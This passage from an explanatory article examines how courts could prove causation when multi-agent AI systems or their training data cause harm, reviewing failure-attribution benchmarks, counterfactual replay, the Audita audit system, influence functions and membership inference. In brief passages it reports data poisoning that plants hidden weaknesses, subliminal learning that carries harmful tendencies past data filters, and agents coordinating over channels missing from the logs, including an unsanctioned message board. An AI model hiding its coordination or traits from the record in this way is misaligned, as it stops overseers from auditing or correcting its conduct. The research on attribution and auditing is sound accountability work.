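| Who&When, 58 runs of hand-built systems | Liao and colleagues | Outputs only | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
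| Who&When, 126 runs of automatically built systems | Liao and colleagues | Outputs only | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built | Wang and colleagues | Outputs only | Yes | – | 24.1% |
| Who&When, automatically built | Wang and colleagues | Outputs only | Yes | – | 53.2% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Chen and colleagues, reading only | Full | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, reading only | Full | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
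| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with replay | Full | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with replay | Full | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In their combined results, Liao and colleagues correctly identified 127 of the 184 agents (69 per cent) and 82 of the 184 steps (45 per cent).

The "correct answer" is the result the system should have produced, which in the dosing case is 5 mg. Many researchers withhold it in their tests because engineers fixing a live system often don't know it. By the time of a lawsuit, the parties usually do know it, so tests that provide the correct answer are more realistic for a court. On TraceElephant, providing it raises accuracy by four to seven percentage points.

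Full traces make a bigger difference to accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the logs, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the step where the failure occurred fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases.

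Log length probably also explains much of the gap between the hand-built systems and the others, since their logs average 52 steps and 9 steps respectively. Random guessing finds the right step in 19 per cent of the shorter logs, and one early method that gave a model the whole log at once did slightly worse.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores of 81 per cent for agents and 63 per cent for steps. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they come from a model trained specifically for the task and tested on a different collection of failures.

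#### Can the labels be trusted?

A high benchmark score means little if the labels are easy to guess. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the benchmarks examined. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, avoids relying on opinion. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Each inserted error is a tested but-for cause, which is better evidence than an expert's reading of a log. But a benchmark made in this way can't contain a case like the old table and the unit error. A run that already held one sufficient error would have failed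 before anyone inserted a second. (Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the cases have more than one acceptable answer.)

#### What a label is worth in court

A method that finds the right step 45 per cent of the time is wrong more often than right, so an English court could not find causation on the balance of probabilities from such a label alone. The 69 per cent accuracy for agents is an average over benchmark tasks, mostly questions that require web research, so it does not give the probability that a particular supplier caused a particular injury.

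Agent-level accuracy also includes correct answers given for the wrong reason. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent, because the same agent may act many times in one run. Suppose a method blames the retrieval agent for a slow reply when that agent's real error was retrieving the old table. The benchmark would count the answer as correct, but the patient has to prove that a specific breach caused the injury. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic tool, not an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability.

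Labels are still useful for deciding where to look. A claimant with 1,300 transcripts and a limited budget would gain a lot from a tool that suggests which thirty to read first.

### Running the incident again with one action changed

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause instead of guessing at it. Canale and Soulis use it to score the diagnoses of other models, in a simulated office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Their procedure has five stages:

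1. Restore the system to its state just before the chosen step, and check that every recorded observation comes back identical, byte for byte.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step with another one.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, five times, and count the successes.
4. Return to the same point, put the original action back and let the agent continue five more times.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

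The fourth stage is a placebo, because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second attempt with no help, and the investigator would otherwise credit that success to the replacement action.

The best of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on 62 failures, though all 13 failed to repair the same five. This result is more encouraging than the scores for reading logs, but the measure is slightly different because any replacement that makes the run succeed counts.

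In the dosing case, the orchestrator could have saved the patient by not sending the order to the pump. A replay would count that change as a fully successful repair, but nobody alleges that the orchestrator's supplier did anything wrong. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not coincide with the earliest cause. When a court applies the but-for test, it has to replace the component's action with what a careful supplier's component would have done.

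The size of the score is also easy to misread. If the patient is injured in 40 per cent of the placebo runs and in 10 per cent of the runs with the corrected action, the score is 30 points. Injuries are four times as common with the original action, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. That is above the balance of probabilities, even though a score of 30 points sounds below it. An expert should report both rates, not only the difference.

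Rare errors make this worse. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that happened again in at least four of the five placebo runs, which is sensible for a benchmark, but an investigator can't choose which accident to explain. If a model makes an error in 8 of 1,000 runs, a correction that eliminates the error scores only 0.8 points.

#### Changing two things at once

A replay that changes one action at a time would give both upstream suppliers a score of zero, because either error alone is enough to empty the syringe. The replayed dose is 5 mg only if the table and the units are both corrected.

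When more than one thing went wrong, investigators need to test combinations of possible causes. Ten possible causes give 1,023 combinations, and each may need many runs. In practice, an expert would use the log to choose which pairs are worth testing, and the other side's expert would ask about those left out.

### When the model cannot be re-run exactly

The first stage of a replay is difficult because a hosted model can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it should always choose its most likely next word. *Causal Agent Replay* attributes this to small rounding differences that depend on how many customers' requests the server processes together. Some current models also do not let the user set the temperature. The software therefore reports an action-match rate, which is how often the replayed agent takes the same action as the original.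 A model run locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replays exactly.

Even without a language model, a run restarted from a saved state can depart from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) replaced the language model with a fixed script in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored each copy and compared the resulting run with the original. The copies were identical by hash, yet the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every run matched.

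Five runs restored from the same copy always agreed with each other. Experts for the patient and the supplier could therefore replay the same saved copy, get the same result and both be wrong about what happened. Agreement between experts does not show that a replay is faithful. The right check is to run the incident with nothing changed and compare it with the original log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish this agreement rate with every causal claim, and found that none of the replay methods they reviewed does so. (In their own test, the final result was the same every time despite the differences along the way, so a poor match does not always change the answer.)

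Without an exact replay, the expert can only compare how often the injury happens with and without the correction, and can usually estimate the probability of necessity only as a range. In the dosing case, this problem is most likely to arise with the checking agent. If that agent is a hosted model and raises an alert in 190 of 200 reruns of the same order, its original failure to raise one was unusual, but the expert cannot tell from the reruns what its supplier did wrong.

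### Audita

Audita, Du and Chen's audit system, drops the assumption that there is a single culprit. Its messages carry two things that ordinary logs lack. Each lists the earlier messages it acted on, and each states the effect its sender intends, such as setting a robot's speed. After an accident, the operator defines the harm (for example, a robot coming within half a metre of a person), and the software then works in three stages:

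1. **Did the effect arrive?** The software checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the state that made the harm true. It drops commands that a lock or a halt stopped in time.
2. **How much did the outcome depend on it?** The software grades the remaining commands and omissions using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A but-for cause gets 1, and two causes that were each enough get 1/2 each.
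3. **Does a replay confirm it?** The software removes the proposed cause, runs the incident again and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin fixed in advance.

In the final report, an agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause. Missing evidence turns a grade into a range. For example, if two commands were each enough to cause the harm and someone deletes one from the record, the grade of the other becomes "between 1/2 and 1", because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that it was the only cause.

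The first stage can separate cases that look the same in a transcript. In one set of tests, either of two commands was enough to cause an accident, but in half the cases a lock had stopped the second from reaching the machine. The messages were identical in both versions, so a method that only reads messages has to give the same verdict on both and must be wrong about one. The same check would also handle the earlier variation in which the syringe is already empty when a second sedative order arrives.

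#### Results

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. One came from a small group of agents solving school arithmetic problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that had to combine the solvers' answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier. The researchers introduced many of the faults deliberately. The other was a simulated factory with several robots. They measured "responsibility error", which adds up the differences between the grades a method gives and the grades the agents should have, so lower is better:

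| Method | Arithmetic agents | Simulated factory (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Replay that changes one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The 0.159 score is for a version that is not given the correct answers to the problems. Providing them makes the score slightly worse, at 0.170, because the method then blames agents for unintentional mistakes.

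Almost every failure of the arithmetic agents had more than one cause. Typically a solver made an error and the aggregator also failed, and correcting either would have prevented the wrong answer. Du and Chen put the share of such joint incidents at 95 to 98 per cent, but their own counts for the three batches (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give a range of 91 to 98 per cent. A label that names only one agent would omit a but-for cause in nearly all of these incidents. Du and Chen see signs of the same problem in Who&When, where in 58.7 per cent of the runs a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent labelled as responsible.

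Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, but the language-model judges identified one in every run, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". These judges all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, and a current one might do better. A court should still ask any expert who relies on such a tool how often it blames an agent when none is at fault.

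#### What the scores measure

Without its rules about each agent's duties, Audita did no better on the arithmetic agents than a replay that changes one step at a time, and in the factory it did worse than the language model. Its advantage in the table therefore comes largely from those rules. The target grades count only agents that breached a duty, so a method that correctly lists every cause loses marks for including agents that didn't. The targets also use the same formula as Audita's grades. Du and Chen wrote separate code to calculate the factory targets, which is a good check for programming errors but doesn't test whether the formula is the right measure of responsibility.

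The duties are open to argument. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. In the dosing case, for example, the retrieval agent complied if its duty was to send the newest table it held, because nobody had given it a newer one, but not if its duty was to send the table currently in force. In litigation, the court decides what the law required, so an expert using Audita should show the results under each standard that the parties propose.

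Identifying the agent that caused the harm also does not prove that its company was careless. Audita can show that the agent's output was a cause of the injury, but the log of the overdose does not record the company's failures to load the new table and to check the sample orders. The patient needs other evidence to connect the output to those failures.

#### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees rest on three conditions:

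- **Exact replay.** On hosted models, its confirmations are only statistical.
- **No influence outside the record.** Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to channels that the log did not cover, and the software then missed 0.157 of the responsibility. It did not shift the blame to anyone innocent in any of 1,200 trials. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, so this condition can fail in practice.
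- **No stolen keys.** Otherwise a valid signature does not show who acted.

When investigators have only an ordinary log and can't re-run anything, most of Audita's components are of no use. On the Who&When benchmark, a version of Audita that only reads the log identified the responsible agent in 40.8 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 32.1 per cent. Language models using the benchmark's own methods reached up to 51.1 per cent for agents and 33.7 per cent for steps.

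The evidence is also narrow, and comes only from school arithmetic and a simulation, with no real robots or commercial systems. Du and Chen based the simulated accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had two causes that were each enough alone, and every accident with several failures needed all of them. If AI failures follow the same pattern, the but-for test will work for most claims and the dosing case will be an exception. Software may well be different, since agents built on the same base model could make the same mistakes.

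#### Errors that no record can catch

Du and Chen prove a limit that applies to any auditor who has only the record of what an agent received and did. If an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest error, no standard of conduct based on that record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Doing both would require knowing the right answer to the task, which the record does not contain.

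A report that clears a dosing model of any breach would not show that the model was safe. This isn't really a problem in a negligence claim, because English and American law do not hold people liable for errors that reasonable care would not have prevented. It matters more under the EU's product liability directive, where the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

Du and Chen also prove that participants can make an innocent agent a genuine but-for cause of harm, so Audita never treats causation alone as culpability.

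### Which tests each result can serve

| Result | Legal test it can serve | What the claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-culprit label | None by itself | A replay, or other proof that the named step made a difference |
| Replay with one correction | But-for test | Proof that the correction matches what a careful company would have done |
| Replay with combined corrections | Rules for causes that were each enough | Proof that each error would have been enough without the other |
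| Graded verdict | NESS test, and defences based on preemption | Proof of each company's breach |

The patient needs only the second row to show but-for causation against the checking agent's supplier. The test is met in England and the United States if the order is blocked when the run is replayed with an alert, and a careful supplier's agent would have raised that alert.

The third and fourth rows matter for the other two suppliers, most directly in an American court that follows the Third Restatement.

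A grade is less helpful for material contribution to damage because it does not measure amounts. In the example of the twenty agents, a court would learn more from the 1 mg each agent added than from the agent's grade of 1/8.

A successful replay would probably hurt a claimant who relies on material increase in risk, because it would show that the cause can be proved scientifically after all.

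## Can harm be traced to the data a model was trained on?

A replay can show that the dosing model misread the units, but not where the model learned to misread them. The claims against the data supplier and the fine-tuner both depend on whether the model learned the mistake from the 200 faulty orders among the 4,000 in the fine-tuning set.

The same question arises when someone deliberately puts bad examples into a training set, which engineers call data poisoning. A few poisoned examples can give a language model a hidden weakness. If an outsider poisoned a supplier's data, the supplier could argue that this deliberate act broke the chain of causation, unless the supplier should have guarded against it.

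Authors, news publishers and picture agencies have also sued AI developers for using their works without permission. Causation is often a simpler question in these cases than in the patient's, because under English and American copyright law, making an unauthorised copy can infringe by itself, subject to exceptions such as fair use in the United States. The claimant may need to prove only that the developer copied the work, not that the work affected the model's output.

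### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect data and give it the order from the incident. The expert has to choose what to put in place of those data:

| New training set | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| The 3,800 sound orders | The fine-tuner found the faulty orders and removed them |
| All 4,000 orders, with the 200 corrected | The data supplier sold accurate orders |
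| None of the 4,000 orders | The fine-tuner never bought the set |

Only the first two rows correspond to an alleged breach, and they can give different results. If the 200 faulty orders were the only ones for sedatives, removing them would leave the model with no sedative orders to learn from, while correcting them would teach it the right units. The claim against the fine-tuner could then fail while the claim against the data supplier succeeded.

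Retraining on a few thousand orders takes little compute, but repeating the pretraining of a general language model takes a lot. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) repeated pretraining on a small scale to measure the effect of a single passage. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Early in training, 24 of the models received one extra passage of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the other eight did not. Each of the 24 had a twin that was identical until then.

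Two of the three texts were ordinary prose. Fifty steps after seeing one of these passages, models predicted it measurably better than models that had seen something else in its place. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. A developer could therefore have trained a model on a document, and the model could have learned from it, without any detectable effect on the finished product. This might not hold for a passage that appears many times or near the end of training.

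### Influence functions

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate its result. The best-known is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It estimates how the model's loss on a test case would change if one training example were missing. The loss is a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given answer, and for a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. For a model trained on n examples, the estimate is:

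change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The two ∇L terms are gradients, which measure how the loss on the test case and the loss on the training example would change with small changes in each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. If the test answer is the misread unit, a positive result means removing the training example would make the misreading less likely.

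For example, suppose a model is just the average of the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, which is 2, and its loss on each number is half the squared distance between that number and the average. According to the approximation, removing the 6 should lower the average by 4/5, to 1.2, while the true answer is 1. With thousands of numbers, the error would be negligible.

Large models are less well behaved than an average. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the assumptions behind the formula:

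1. The loss is smooth enough to differentiate twice.
2. The loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point.
3. Training has reached that lowest point.

Neural networks usually violate the second and third assumptions. Engineers compensate by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix and adding a small constant to its diagonal, but this changes what the result measures. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for language models approximate the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining without the example. This response is roughly what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. The but-for test, however, concerns a model that was never trained on the example.

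The Hessian is also very large, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so every practical method approximates it. The methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

#### Do they find the right examples?

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three such approximations against real retraining. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether the methods ranked those sentences as influential. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites a study by Ruis and colleagues, which used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only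 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Training documents are much harder to trace when many of them repeat the same information, as 200 orders containing the same mistake would. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, it found fewer than 10 per cent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. A simple keyword search did well throughout.

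Part of the problem is that the usual gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives a word in a training document a probability of p, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so at a probability of 0.99 the word's contribution is multiplied by 0.01. The more thoroughly the dosing model had learned to write "milligrams", the less the faulty orders would stand out. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Averaged over their tests, these changes increased the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

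They also checked the first of these changes by retraining on a separate collection of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 8 per cent when TRAK used the usual gradient and by 40 per cent when it used the corrected one. An expert who relied on the older version could have cleared a data supplier whose documents did affect the model.

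### Predicting what happens when data are removed

Some methods predict the effect of removing a whole group of examples. Researchers usually judge them by the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to leave out, each of the same size.
2. Retrain the model without each subset and record its loss on the test case.
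3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those losses.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results, which compares their rank order.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. In the usual version, which *FrED* (2026) states formally, the prediction for a subset is the sum of the individual scores of the examples in it.

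MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating the Hessian. It works backwards through every step of the training run to find how the final loss depended on the weight given to each example. In the paper that introduced it, MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, with 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data removed. The older methods tested there did no better than guessing.

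Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, calculated scores for MAGIC and for a cheaper method of their own, SPELL, which shares 100 backward passes among 500 test cases:

| Model | Method | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages | MAGIC | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Same language model | SPELL | 0.55 | 0.55 |
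| Image classifier, 10 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Same image classifier | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Results for pretraining are much weaker. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested their method on a model with 50 million parameters, trained on a pool of 10 billion tokens. They reported an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method they tested.

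A score near 1 is impressive, but it doesn't mean that MAGIC would settle the dosing case. The tests remove random examples, whereas the 200 faulty orders all push the model in the same direction, and MAGIC becomes less accurate as the removed portion grows. The score also ignores scale, so a method that predicted every change to be ten times too large could still score 1. (MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, but those of the older methods were not.)

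For each prediction it explains, MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. When the patient's expert already suspects 200 particular orders, retraining without them takes less computation and gives the actual result. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which data to suspect, because it can produce a shortlist to test by retraining.

### Why a high score is not yet a cause

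Most attribution methods measure a change in loss, which is related to the court's question of whether the model would have written something else without the data. If removing some data raises the loss on the harmful answer by d, the answer becomes less likely by a factor of eᵈ. That factor is the relative risk, so the probability of necessity is at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ. This bound exceeds 0.5 only when d is more than about 0.69.

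Suppose the dosing model has a 90 per cent chance of misreading the order from the incident. Removing one supplier's data raises the loss by 0.05, which reduces the chance to about 86 per cent. That supplier may rank first of a thousand, but the model would very probably have misread the order anyway. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, the loss would have to rise by 4.5. An expert who presents only the ranking leaves out the size of the change, which is needed to judge whether removing the data would have prevented the error.

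#### One example and the whole set

The effects of single examples also do not add up to the effect of a supplier's whole set. Imagine that the chance of a misreading depends on the number of faulty orders like this:

| Faulty orders in the training set | Chance of misreading the order |
|---|---|
| 200 | 90% |
| 199 | 89.98% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 0 | 1% |

Removing any one order lowers the chance by 0.02 percentage points. Those effects add up to 4 points across 200 orders, but removing all 200 together lowers the chance by 89 points. The alleged breach was selling the whole faulty batch, so although the data supplier's expert could truthfully testify that no single order made a noticeable difference, that evidence would be irrelevant.

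Adding up scores can also exaggerate a group's influence. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that it can count near-duplicates many times. They instead score a group by how much more uncertain the answer would become without it, and their method could retrieve the poisoned examples in controlled attacks. Min and colleagues subtract a penalty when examples in a group overlap, which is one reason their score in pretraining was about twice that of the best earlier method.

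#### Two suppliers with the same mistake

Duplicate data from different suppliers raises the same problem that the old table and the unit error raised between components. Suppose the fine-tuner had bought the same 200 faulty orders from two companies, A and B, and either batch alone was enough to teach the model the mistake. Retraining without only one company's batch would leave the error in place, so under the but-for test neither company caused it.

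The expert should therefore also train a model without either batch. If that model reads the units correctly, the two companies are in the same position as the two upstream suppliers, and the same rules apply for causes that were each enough on their own. If instead 200 websites had each contributed one faulty order, and any 150 of the orders would have been enough, the case would resemble the twenty people pushing the bus. Material contribution to damage would be the natural argument in England, provided that one order in 200 counts as more than negligible and that each website had breached a duty. The second condition would be hard to meet, since few websites owe a duty to the patients of a hospital that uses a model trained on their pages.

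#### Luck in training

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how this randomness affects attribution by removing single images from small training sets and retraining repeatedly. With 500 photographs and random starting parameters, the average p-value for the effect of an image was 0.69, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from noise. A few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and the researchers recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

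Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing every random choice. They then ask how one specific model would have behaved with different training data, not how a new model would behave on average. Their question is closer to the legal one because the patient's claim concerns one particular model.

Fixing the random choices assumes that they would have been the same without the faulty orders, like the shared random numbers discussed earlier. Giving the 200 faulty orders a weight of zero leaves every other order in its original place in the training run. Deleting them can move the remaining orders into different batches, which may change the model for reasons unrelated to their content. An expert should try both methods and repeat the training with several seeds. If the answer changes with the seed, the expert should tell the court how often.

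### Does attribution get harder as training sets grow?

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) found a way to remove any one source of training data from an image generator without retraining it. They trained a group of 22 or 24 models, each on about half the data, and averaged their outputs. To remove a source, they dropped every model that had seen it. They chose each model's half so that dropping those models never completely removed any other source.

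The researchers generated the same image again with each source removed in turn and measured the largest change. That change shrank as the training sets grew from a few hundred to more than 160,000 images. Extending the trend to 100 million images suggested that removing any one source would make no visible difference. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever source the researchers removed. They call such images unattributable.

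They also found that, in the larger sets, removing the training image that looked most like the output often changed almost nothing. Someone who infers from a close resemblance that the model relied on a particular image may therefore well be wrong.

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable images might get round existing copyright standards, because the generator did not need access to any particular work. That is doubtful where the complaint is that the developer made copies for training, since those copies existed whatever the model later produced. Sources may also have contributed to an "unattributable" image, because the researchers removed only one source at a time. This applies the but-for test to each source separately, and under that test none of the twenty people who pushed the bus would count as a cause either.

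Later work partly supports the finding. The passages in Speck and Shepard's experiment had no detectable effect by the end of pretraining, although that study did not vary the size of the training set. But in tests by Yu and colleagues, increasing the number of different facts harmed attribution less than repeating each fact in more documents. Although they measured how well approximate methods find documents, not the effect of removing them, the result suggests that duplication may matter more than size. If so, a rare source in a huge corpus, perhaps one containing a hospital's unusual abbreviation, could be easier to trace than a common one in a small corpus.

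### Proving that a developer used a work

Before showing how a work affected a model, a claimant may have to prove that the developer trained the model on it. Membership inference techniques try to determine this from the model's behaviour. Typically, the claimant measures how well the model predicts the work and argues that it could not do so well without having been trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that using a membership inference test as proof is statistically unsound. To be convincing, the test needs a low false positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the work. Measuring that rate requires similar models that were not trained on the work. Outsiders do not know a large commercial model's training data or method and could not afford to repeat its training.

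Researchers have tried three substitutes, and the paper criticises each:

- **Comparing the work with newer texts.** The model cannot have seen articles from after its training ended, but those articles also mention new events and people, so the model may find them less familiar for that reason alone.
- **Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff.** This reduces the difference in content, but it tests only a narrow period, and developers may have collected some sources much earlier than the official date.
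- **Comparing the published version with unpublished drafts.** Final versions differ from drafts, and publication itself changes what other people write.

The paper illustrates the last problem with *Harry Potter*. Suppose the author had picked the hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the books would influence it indirectly through reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles that use the name.

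Zhang and colleagues offer three alternatives. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a work before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model finds that number more familiar than 99 per cent of the billion possible numbers. If the developer had not used the article, the chance of this would be at most 1 per cent, with no need to train another model. (This does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the developer used it, which also depends on the other evidence.)

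An owner can also watermark a text by subtly favouring words from a secret list. A model that learns from the text tends to favour them too, and tests can detect this even when only 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. The remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A match of about 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

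Canaries and watermarks don't help someone whose work has been online for years without them. That person has to extract a passage from the model or obtain the developer's records, and many works leave too little trace in the model to be extracted.

The criticism of membership inference is persuasive for closed commercial models, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers accept that the false positive rate can be measured by someone who controls the data and can retrain the model. An expert with access to the fine-tuner's files could do this. An English civil court would not insist on a false positive rate below 1 per cent, but it would need some reason to think the rate was low, and an outsider's membership test does not provide one.

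None of this proves causation in the patient's sense. A canary can show that the developer used an article, but the article may have had no effect on the output in dispute.

### When one model learns from another

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, which they call synthetic data. When they do this to copy a stronger model's abilities, they call it distillation. The model that writes the text is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student.

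Suppose a second company runs 10,000 invented orders through the dosing model and trains its own cheaper model on the answers. At an error rate of 8 in 1,000, about 80 of the answers have the wrong units. The new model learns the mistake, and one of its errors injures a patient at another hospital, even though the 200 faulty orders were not in its training data.

An influence function applied to the student could at best identify the 80 wrong answers, because the data supplier's orders are not in the student's training set. To test the whole chain, an expert would have to retrain the teacher without the 200 orders, have it answer the same 10,000 questions, and retrain the student on the new answers. Deleting the 80 wrong answers and retraining only the student would test the effect of a separate breach, the second company's failure to check those answers.

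The uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the faulty orders caused the teacher's mistakes, and a 70 per cent chance that those mistakes caused the student's. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent, just below the balance of probabilities. But a judge who considered each step separately could find both proved, treat both as certain and hold that the faulty orders caused the injury.

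Checking synthetic data may not be enough to trace harm to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, although the data never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

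The experiments tested general preferences and tendencies, so it is uncertain whether a narrow habit such as misreading units would spread in the same way. If it did, an expert who read every line of the synthetic data would find nothing wrong. A keyword search would also find nothing, though it worked well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts. The expert would need to compare students of two teachers, one teacher trained on the faulty orders and the other on the sound orders.

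This would also affect breach. A company that had carefully inspected its synthetic data could argue that no reasonable check would have revealed the problem. That argument has become weaker since the research appeared, at least for a company that knowingly used a teacher and a student with the same base model.

### From 4,000 orders to a pretraining corpus

The evidence is strongest when the suspect data belong to a small fine-tuning set and the expert has that set, the base model and the training settings. In the dosing case, the expert could train 20 models on the original 4,000 orders and 20 on the 3,800 sound ones, using different seeds, and then give each model the order from the incident once.

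Suppose 18 models in the first group misread the units and one in the second group does. The relative risk is 18, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. Even with so few models, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk starts at about 2.6, above the threshold of 2. Training another 20 models on corrected orders would separately test the effect of the data supplier's breach. The experiment does not require an influence function, and the other side's expert can repeat it.

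Suppose the fine-tuner replies that the base model had learned the mistake from a web page about medicines. Only the base model's developer could retrain it, and doing so to test one page would be far too expensive. The page may also have near-copies on other sites, and its effect may have faded long before training ended. The best pretraining score above, 0.36, came from a model with only 50 million parameters and was for whole subsets of data, not single pages. If an attribution method ranked the page first, the fine-tuner would have a lead to investigate, but only very weak evidence that the page caused the unit error.

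The fine-tuner would do better to test the base model on the same order. If the base model also misreads the units, that supports the fine-tuner's defence, regardless of where the base model learned the mistake.

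## Does tracing a model's internal workings show what caused its output?

Running the base model on the order from the incident would show whether it also misreads the units, but not what goes wrong inside it. To find that out, researchers change a model's activations and see how the answer changes. They have unusual control over these experiments because they know every connection in the network and can change any part of it, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*. But most of the parts have no obvious meaning.

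### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". The method compares three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model will probably answer wrongly.
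3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put one saved activation back in its place, then let the model continue.

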